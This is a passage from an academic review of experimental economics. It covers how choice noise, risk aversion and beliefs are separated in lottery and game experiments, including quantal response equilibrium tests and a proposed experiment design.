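All three families also avoid forced reversals when people choose among more than two lotteries. Random-parameter models do not always avoid them, even though they rank people correctly in choices between two lotteries. The drawback of the new families is that their parameters are harder to compare with earlier estimates, most of which use CRRA utility. Models of games with CRRA utility and logit noise have the same weakness, which affects how researchers should compare estimates from different payoffs.

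### Is risk aversion itself a kind of noise?

In the models above, risk aversion is a real preference that noise can hide or imitate. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2017), in *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias*, suggest instead that people avoid small risks because they perceive amounts of money imprecisely. They published a later version of the theory in 2021 as *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*.

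The theory assumes that people perceive amounts of money as subjects in early psychology experiments perceived lights and sounds. People form a noisy impression of each amount on a logarithmic scale, then adjust it towards the amounts they usually see. The adjustment is sensible, because an impression of an unusually large amount is probably too high. But the adjustment also makes large amounts look closer to small ones than they are.

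Suppose the adjustment shrinks differences between logarithms to 80% of their true size. An amount twice as large as another then seems only 1.74 times as large on average. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should be indifferent between a sure $10 and an even chance of $20. With this shrinkage, however, they are equally likely to choose either option only when the prize is about $23.80, which is also where a CRRA player with r = 0.2 would be indifferent. In general, if differences shrink to a fraction β of their true size, the person seems to have an r of 1 − β.

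The one-half rule therefore fails even though the person doesn't dislike risk. If the prize is $22, they take the sure $10 more than half the time, although the gamble averages $11. The noise in their impressions is symmetric, but their correction for it pushes their choices toward the sure payment.

Economists associate an old puzzle about small stakes with Matthew Rabin. If people judge gambles by their effect on total wealth, a utility function curved enough to explain caution over a few dollars implies absurd caution over large sums. Imprecise perception can explain small-stakes caution without any curvature. Oprea's finding that people distort the value of guaranteed payments that come in complicated parts also suggests that some apparent risk aversion has little to do with risk.

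Holt and Laury's results are harder to explain this way. Their hypothetical and real lists at 20 times the stakes showed the same amounts, yet of the 93 people who completed both, 44 were more cautious with real money and only 7 were less so. People may have looked at the numbers more carefully when the money was real, but perceiving the numbers more precisely should have made them less cautious.

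If imprecise perception causes caution, people who choose more noisily should usually seem more risk averse. In Andersson and colleagues' Danish experiment, people with lower test scores chose more noisily, but their estimated r was not significantly higher. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the noise may have come from inattention rather than from misperceiving the amounts.

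### Comparing choices with stated prices

Researchers have long treated differences in measured risk aversion between tasks as evidence that people lack stable risk preferences. For example, people often choose the safer of two lotteries but state a higher price for the riskier one, so they look more risk averse when choosing than when pricing. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) ask how much of this difference could come from noise.

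Suppose everyone in a group slightly prefers the safer of two lotteries. If choosing is easy and pricing is hard, 90% might choose the safer lottery while only 60% state a higher price for it, because their answers are noisier when they price. It would be stronger evidence that preferences changed if most people favored the safer lottery in one task and the riskier one in the other. But even that can happen with stable preferences if people's preferences differ, because noise may affect those who prefer the safer lottery more than those who prefer the riskier one.

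O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and another 424 from two recent papers. In roughly 70% to 80% of them, people looked more risk averse when choosing. But the results of 80% to 90% of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences plus noise.

These tests are lenient because they use only the share of people who favoured the safer lottery in each task. For the two recent papers, the researchers could also link each person's choices to their stated prices. They divided these data into 84 groups and, assuming that preferences and noise were both normally distributed, rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groups.

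However, the differences did not all run in the expected direction. Choices implied more risk aversion than prices in about half the groups, and less in the other half. Choices tended to look more cautious than prices when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome lottery, and less cautious when the lottery had three outcomes. Noise can therefore explain much of the gap in the older experiments, but the tasks are not interchangeable.

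### Noise and the common ratio effect

Noise can also make one person's risk attitude seem to change with the odds. Suppose a risk-neutral person chooses between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $35. Under a logit rule with a precision of 1, they take the sure amount 88% of the time, because its average payoff is $2 higher. Dividing both chances of winning by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $35. The difference in average payoff falls to 50 cents, and the person takes the safer option only 62% of the time.

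Someone who maximises expected utility without error would make the same choice in both cases. Here noise alone produces a shift towards the riskier option when the odds fall. Economists call this shift the common ratio effect and usually take it as evidence against expected utility.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, recommend a stricter test that counts the effect only if the majority choice changes. The person in the example chooses the safer option more than half the time in both cases, so they don't count as showing the effect. The test uses the same one-half rule as before, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid show works for many kinds of noise.

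In a survey of 143 earlier studies, 78% had reported evidence consistent with the common ratio effect. Under the stricter test, 41% show the effect and 7% show the reverse. Echenique and Tserenjigmid conclude that the effect is real and common.

In 2024, McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to state values for the lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise can bias these valuation tests too. But when they applied their own test to McGranaghan and colleagues' choice data, the effect and its reverse each appeared in only 10% of cases. The older studies mostly used a narrow range of payoffs and probabilities in which the effect is more likely to appear, so how often it appears depends heavily on which lotteries researchers choose.

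## Estimating noise and risk attitudes together from game data

When people choose between lotteries, the researcher knows the odds they face. In a game, researchers often have only the frequencies with which players chose each action, and must estimate from these both how noisy players' choices are and how much players dislike risk. What researchers can infer from the frequencies depends heavily on what they assume about the random term.

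### What unrestricted noise can fit

If researchers assume almost nothing about the payoff perturbations, data from a single game cannot contradict QRE. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove this for any finite game and any choice frequencies in which players use every action at least sometimes. They construct mean-zero perturbations that make those frequencies a QRE.

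In Game 4, Right paid Column players about 20 cents more on average than Left, given what Row players did, yet Column players chose Left 65% of the time. To apply the construction to this game, suppose Left's perturbation is +40 cents with probability 65% and about −74 cents otherwise, and Right has none. The perturbation averages zero, and a risk-neutral Column player prefers Left exactly 65% of the time. The same method works for Row, so a risk-neutral QRE fits Game 4 perfectly.

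The example perturbs only one action's payoff, but the theorem also holds when every action's perturbation has the same distribution, as long as the perturbations can be correlated. For example, suppose a pointer is spun on a circular dial marked from 0 to 100 cents. Right's perturbation is the number where the pointer stops, and Left's is the number 35 cents further round. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere on the dial, so they have the same distribution, with an average of 50 cents (subtracting 50 from each makes the average zero). In 65% of spins, Left's number is 35 cents higher than Right's, which outweighs the 20-cent difference in payoffs. In the rest, it is 65 cents lower.

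Haile and colleagues take this to mean that a good fit is informative only if the researcher's other assumptions rule out many outcomes. They do not see it as a criticism of QRE itself. Assuming independent logit errors usually rules out many outcomes, but not always. In one three-action game, this assumption allows almost any split between two of the actions when players almost never choose the third, provided that they choose the better of the two at least as often as the other. Haile and colleagues suggest computing the full range of outcomes a model allows in a game before judging its fit.

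### Restrictions that make QRE testable

Goeree and colleagues responded with regular QRE, which places its restrictions on choice probabilities instead of on the payoff perturbations. Players choose every action with positive probability, and these probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. If one action's expected payoff rises while the others stay the same, players choose it more often (responsiveness). They also choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones (monotonicity).

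Monotonicity extends the one-half rule to any number of actions, and researchers can test it in a single game. The choices in Game 4 violate monotonicity if players are risk neutral. Regular QRE therefore rules out the perturbations constructed above, so researchers have to consider risk aversion, wrong beliefs or other motives.

Testing responsiveness means comparing games, so it requires an assumption about how noise changes between them. The usual assumption, invariance, is that the distribution of the perturbations stays the same when payoffs change. Under invariance, if Risky's advantage over Safe grows from one game to the next, Row cannot choose Risky less often. Haile and colleagues prove a version for any number of actions. If we rank the actions by how much their expected payoffs rose between the two games, the total probability of the highest-ranked action, of the top two, and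 so on, cannot fall.

Invariance rules out noise that grows with risk, so a researcher who wants to test for such noise cannot assume invariance. Haile and colleagues note that perturbations might be more variable for larger payoffs. They offer the weaker assumption that a player's noise stays the same when only the opponent's payoffs change. This allows noise to depend on the range of the player's possible prizes, but not on payoff variance, because the variance changes with the opponent's behaviour.

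Restricting the perturbations so that players always choose better actions more often can make a model too restrictive. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, show this with a game in which one player's three actions all yield 5 if the opponent plays a dominant action, and otherwise yield 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the opponent nearly always plays the dominant action, and the player chooses the three actions 3%, 35% and 62% of the time. Regular QRE allows this because the player chooses better actions more often. But no model with additive perturbations that respects the payoff order in every game can produce it, because in such a model the player never chooses the middle action more than a third of the time.

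To see why in a simple case, suppose the perturbations are three different numbers, assigned to the actions in a random order. The middle action cannot be chosen if it gets the smallest number or if the best action gets the largest. That leaves three of the six possible orders. In one of them, the middle action gets the largest number and the best action gets the second largest, so the gap between those numbers must exceed the best action's payoff advantage over the middle action. In another, the worst action gets the largest number and the middle action gets the second largest, so the same gap must be smaller than the middle action's payoff advantage over the worst. These conditions cannot both hold, because the best action's advantage over the middle action is larger than the middle action's advantage over the worst. The middle action is therefore chosen in at most two of the six orders.

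Velez and Brown do not test whether people behave this way. Their result does not affect games with two actions, where the two approaches allow the same behaviour.

### Why r and precision trade off

Most researchers avoid these questions by assuming logit errors and CRRA utility, but r and the precision λ are then hard to estimate separately. The payoffs in Game 4 run from 10 to 370 cents, a range of 360. With r = 0.44, utility, x^0.56, runs from about 3.6 to 27.4, a range of about 24. Differences in utility are therefore about a fifteenth as large overall as differences in payoffs, so λ must be about fifteen times as large to keep choices equally noisy.

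The fifteenfold figure depends on the units. In dollars, the range falls only from 3.60 to 1.81, so precision needs to roughly double. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, explain that precision is measured in units of inverse utility, so multiplying all utilities by K and dividing precision by K leaves the equilibria unchanged. On Goeree and colleagues' utility scale of 0 to 1, their noise estimate for Game 4 corresponds to a precision of 6.7.

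Rescaling utility removes the problem of units, but the data must still determine both the precision and the risk parameter r. In a logit model, the log odds of choosing one action over another equal the precision times the difference in expected utility. For any given r, each player's choice frequencies therefore imply a precision. The table shows these values for Game 4, with utility scaled from 0 to 1.

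| r | Precision implied by Row's choices | Precision implied by Column's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | none |
| 0.30 | 1.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.40 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| 0.44 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.50 | none | 5.7 |

"None" means that players mostly chose the action with the lower expected utility, which no positive precision can explain. The two columns nearly agree at r = 0.44, but this gives an estimate of r only if we assume that Row and Column players are equally precise. Without that assumption, any r between about 0.17 and 0.50 fits both frequencies exactly. Even with equal precision, we are estimating two parameters from two frequencies, so no data remain to test the model.

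Data from more games can help, depending on how the games differ. With CRRA utility, higher stakes make people choose the better option more often, but this effect is smaller when r is larger, so its size would reveal r if noise stayed the same. But if noise grew in proportion to payoffs, risk-neutral people would choose the better option no more often at higher stakes, and a researcher who assumed constant noise would conclude that their r was close to 1. Beggs found that precision differed even between games A to D, so assuming constant noise is risky.

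### Estimating the shape of utility and noise

Changing only the opponent's payoffs is more useful, because it changes the player's odds but not the prizes. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), shows that researchers can then estimate utility and noise together without assuming a formula for either.

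In the Safe-or-Risky game, let q be the chance of Left and F an unknown curve that turns differences in expected utility into choice probabilities. Then

Pr(Risky) = F(u(0) − u(5) + q(u(11) − u(0))).

Changing Column's payoffs changes q but not Row's utilities. The expression inside F is a straight line in q for any u, so plotting Row's choices against q traces out the shape of F. Repeating this with a different prize for Risky should give the same curve, which tests QRE. How the line shifts as the prize changes then reveals the utility function. The method assumes that players maximise expected utility, know the opponent's true frequencies and have the same noise in every game.

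Wrong assumptions about utility or noise can make researchers reject QRE when it is true. Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated 2,000 choices per role by risk-averse players who followed QRE exactly. A test that should wrongly reject QRE 5% of the time rejected it in at least 94% of simulations when it assumed risk neutrality. When the test used the correct utility function but wrongly assumed logit errors, it rejected QRE in 33% or 100% of simulations, depending on the true noise distribution. The flexible version of the test rejected QRE in 7% to 8% of simulations.

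They then ran an experiment in Vienna in which 100 people each played 200 versions of matching pennies with changing opponents. One prize for each player varied between €10 and €48, and the other payoffs were €8 or €16. The table shows a statistic measuring the whole group's departures from QRE. It also shows the share of individuals for whom the test rejected the hypothesis that they chose better actions more often in the way QRE requires.

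| Utility | Errors | Departure from QRE | Individuals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | Logit | 246 | 70% |
| Flexible | Logit | 182 | about 50% |
| Risk neutral | Flexible | 95 | about 50% |
| Flexible | Flexible | 94 | 30% |

For the group, flexible utility improved the model a lot when errors were assumed to be logit, but hardly at all once the errors were flexible too. Curved utility had apparently been compensating for the wrong error distribution in the logit model. The estimated utility function was nearly linear up to about €40 and showed significant risk aversion only above that. Values of r from logit models may therefore partly reflect a wrong error distribution, but this does not explain Game 4, where players crossed the one-half line. The Vienna payoffs also never fell below €8, so players had less reason to avoid a very bad outcome.

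The estimated errors were very small or very large more often than logit errors are. A mixture of careful and careless people could produce this pattern even if each person had logit errors. People also favoured the action at the top of the screen, as if it paid about €3 more. Such a bias can move the share of people choosing an action across one-half even if no one is risk averse.

QRE still failed for the group as a whole in every version, although the flexible models came close to the observed frequencies. The lower rejection rate for individuals is partly to be expected, because a more flexible model fits more behavior. But in simulations with 200 choices, the individual test rejected QRE for at least 94% of players who responded to wrong beliefs, so it can detect at least some departures from QRE.

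### A test that does not specify the errors

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, test QRE without estimating the noise at all. They assume a utility function and invariance, but the errors can have almost any distribution. For any two games, QRE then requires

Σⱼ (uⱼ′ − uⱼ)(pⱼ′ − pⱼ) ≥ 0,

where uⱼ and pⱼ are an action's expected utility and probability in one game, and uⱼ′ and pⱼ′ are the same quantities in the other. Roughly, players must shift towards the actions that improved most. With two actions, this means only that a larger advantage cannot make an action less popular. With three or more, similar inequalities also apply to longer sequences of games that return to the starting one, a property called cyclic monotonicity.

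In their experiment, 96 students in California played versions of O'Neill's card game with different payoffs for Row. The table shows how Row players' choices changed between two of the games, with expected payoffs calculated from Column players' actual choices.

| Row's action | Expected payoff, first and second game | Frequency, first and second game |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16.2, 17.8 | 27%, 47% |
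| Two | 16.5, 19.7 | 35%, 22% |
| Joker | 17.3, 17.3 | 38%, 31% |

Action Two improved most, but players chose it less often. The sum in the inequality is about −0.09, so risk-neutral players with constant noise could not produce exactly these frequencies. The second game raised one payoff for action One from 10 to 20, and Row players apparently responded to the increase without fully allowing for how Column players would react.

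Using all four games, Melo and colleagues rejected QRE for the pooled data. All the violations came from Row players. When they tested each person separately, they could not reject QRE for 67 of the 96 people. But people played each game only 10 or 20 times in a session, so these individual tests are only weak evidence that most people followed QRE.

The pooled results were the same for every CRRA coefficient Melo and colleagues tried, from 0 to 0.99. In the comparison above, square-root utility raises the sum just above zero, but the test on all the games still rejects QRE. Melo and colleagues explain that the payoffs in these games are similar enough that curvature has little effect on the comparisons. Allowing for risk aversion therefore does not reconcile QRE with the data, but the small effect of curvature also means that the experiment provides little evidence about how risk-averse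 the participants were.

### When estimation methods disagree

Even with logit errors and known utilities, the estimated precision can depend on how the researcher fits the model. Bland and Turocy compare two common methods. In the equilibrium method, the researcher finds the QRE choice frequencies that make the data most likely. In the empirical payoff method, the researcher calculates each action's expected payoff from the observed frequencies, then fits a logit rule to each player's choices as if that player were playing alone.

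They applied both methods to Ochs's game with a top prize of 4. Each cell shows the percentage of Up choices, then of Left choices, with the estimated precision in brackets.

| Rounds | Observed | Equilibrium method | Empirical payoff method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 53, 37 | 62, 38 (1.9) | 56, 49 (1.0) |
| 17–32 | 57, 39 | 61, 41 (1.6) | 60, 44 (1.5) |
| 33–48 | 61, 30 | 61, 30 (3.3) | 62, 38 (3.3) |
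| 49–52 | 46, 29 | 50, 20 (infinite) | 50, 50 (0) |

For the last four rounds, the equilibrium method estimates that players made no errors, while the other method estimates that they chose at random. Given how often their opponents chose each action, Up was better for Row and Left was better for Column, but both groups chose these actions less than half the time, so the best-fitting logit rule has a precision of zero. The equilibrium method selects the Nash equilibrium, as in Turocy's earlier analysis, because no QRE of this game has Row choosing Up less than half the time.

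If the observed frequencies form an exact QRE, the two methods agree. A large disagreement therefore suggests that the model does not describe the data well, or that the sample is too small to tell. Estimates from studies that used different methods may not be directly comparable. Hoelzemann and colleagues used the equilibrium method for their group results and the empirical payoff method for individuals.

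### Similar games that imply different risk attitudes

If players have a stable taste for safety, the values of r should also be similar in similar games. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, find that they often differ. They examine two matching-pennies games that differ only in Row's payoff from Up when Column plays Left, which is $3.20 in one game and $0.44 in the other. All other payoffs are $0.40 or $0.80. The table gives the precision per 10 cents that each role's choices imply if players are risk neutral.

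| Row's prize | Up | Left | Precision, Row | Precision, Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.20 | 96% | 16% | 2.84 | 0.45 |
| $0.44 | 8% | 80% | 5.09 | 0.41 |

Column players seem about equally precise in both games, but Row players chose much more decisively than that precision allows. If Row players had the same precision as Column players, they would have to be risk seeking in the first game, with utility of about x^1.7, and no utility function could explain their choices in the second. Some attacker-defender games would instead require extreme risk aversion. Kovach and Tserenjigmid consider it implausible that people's risk attitudes change this much between such similar games.

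The evidence for extreme risk aversion is fragile, though. In the attacker-defender game that seems to require it, the two actions' average payoffs differed by only 0.03 points, and if Left had been played one percentage point more often, the other action would have had the higher average. When two actions are almost equally good, a small sampling error can greatly change the implied r.

Their alternative is focal QRE, in which actions that stand out receive a fixed bonus before the player chooses. In these two games, the bonus applies to Up when its prize is $3.20 and to Down when that prize is $0.44. With a bonus of about 55 cents and a precision of 0.42, the predicted frequencies of Up are 95% and 7.5% respectively, close to those observed. The bonus is large, however, since most of the payoffs differ by only 40 cents.

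Wrong beliefs could explain part of what the bonus explains. If Row players in the first game expected Left 35% of the time instead of 16%, a precision of 0.45 would explain their choices without a bonus. In the second game, even if Row players believed that Column never plays Left, the model would predict Up 16% of the time, twice the observed frequency.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid propose a rule based on regret, so that the focal actions are not chosen after seeing the data. An action is focal if its maximum regret, the most by which another action could have paid more, is no higher than average. The rule picks the right actions in the two matching-pennies games. In Game 4, however, the maximum regret is 170 cents for the safe action and 150 cents for the risky one, so the rule gives the bonus to the risky actions. A risk-neutral model with that bonus cannot explain why Column players mostly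 chose the safe action.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate noise, beliefs and risk attitudes by changing the risk of each action without changing the difference between the actions' average payoffs. Several groups of Column players would first play the Safe-or-Risky game for dollars, with different payoffs for Column in each group so that some groups choose Left more often than others. The experimenter would record their choices and pay them. New participants would then play as Row against choices drawn at random from one of these groups. Because the Column players would already have been paid, Row's decisions could not affect anyone else's earnings.

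Each Row player faces two versions of the game, the original and one with the bonus from the test suggested by Sandomirskiy and colleagues' theorem. The bonus adds $11 whenever the recorded choice is Right, so Risky pays a certain $11 and Safe becomes the gamble. The table shows how often Row would choose Risky, with a precision of 1, against a group that played Left half the time.

| Explanation | Original game | With the bonus |
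|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral, correct beliefs | 62% | 62% |
| Noise that grows with the spread of the payoff difference | 52% | 52% |
| Risk neutral, expects Left 40% of the time | 35% | 35% |
| Risk averse, correct beliefs | 28% | 87% |

(The last row applies the logit rule to certainty equivalents, using CARA utility with r = 0.1.)

A mistaken belief about Left has the same effect in both versions, because the bonus does not depend on Row's action. But risk aversion has opposite effects in the two versions, because the bonus makes Risky the safe choice. Even mild risk aversion, with a CARA coefficient of 0.02, would give 55% in one version and 69% in the other. About 185 independent choices in each version would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

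The experimenter would tell half the Row players how often their group chose Left, and ask the others to state their beliefs. If people avoid Risky in the original game only when they do not know the odds, the likely cause is their beliefs or a dislike of depending on other people. The stated beliefs help to separate these two causes. If people who know the odds avoid Risky in the original game but choose it with the bonus, they are probably risk-averse. If they avoid Risky in both versions, the cause is more likely a bias towards one action, so the experimenter should also randomise which action appears at the top of the screen.

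The chance of Left would vary across the groups of Column players from, say, 20% to 80%, while Row's prizes stayed the same. Row's choices would then trace out the noise curve, as in Hoelzemann and colleagues' method. The researchers could estimate noise and risk aversion from half of the groups and use the estimates to predict Row's choices against the other half.
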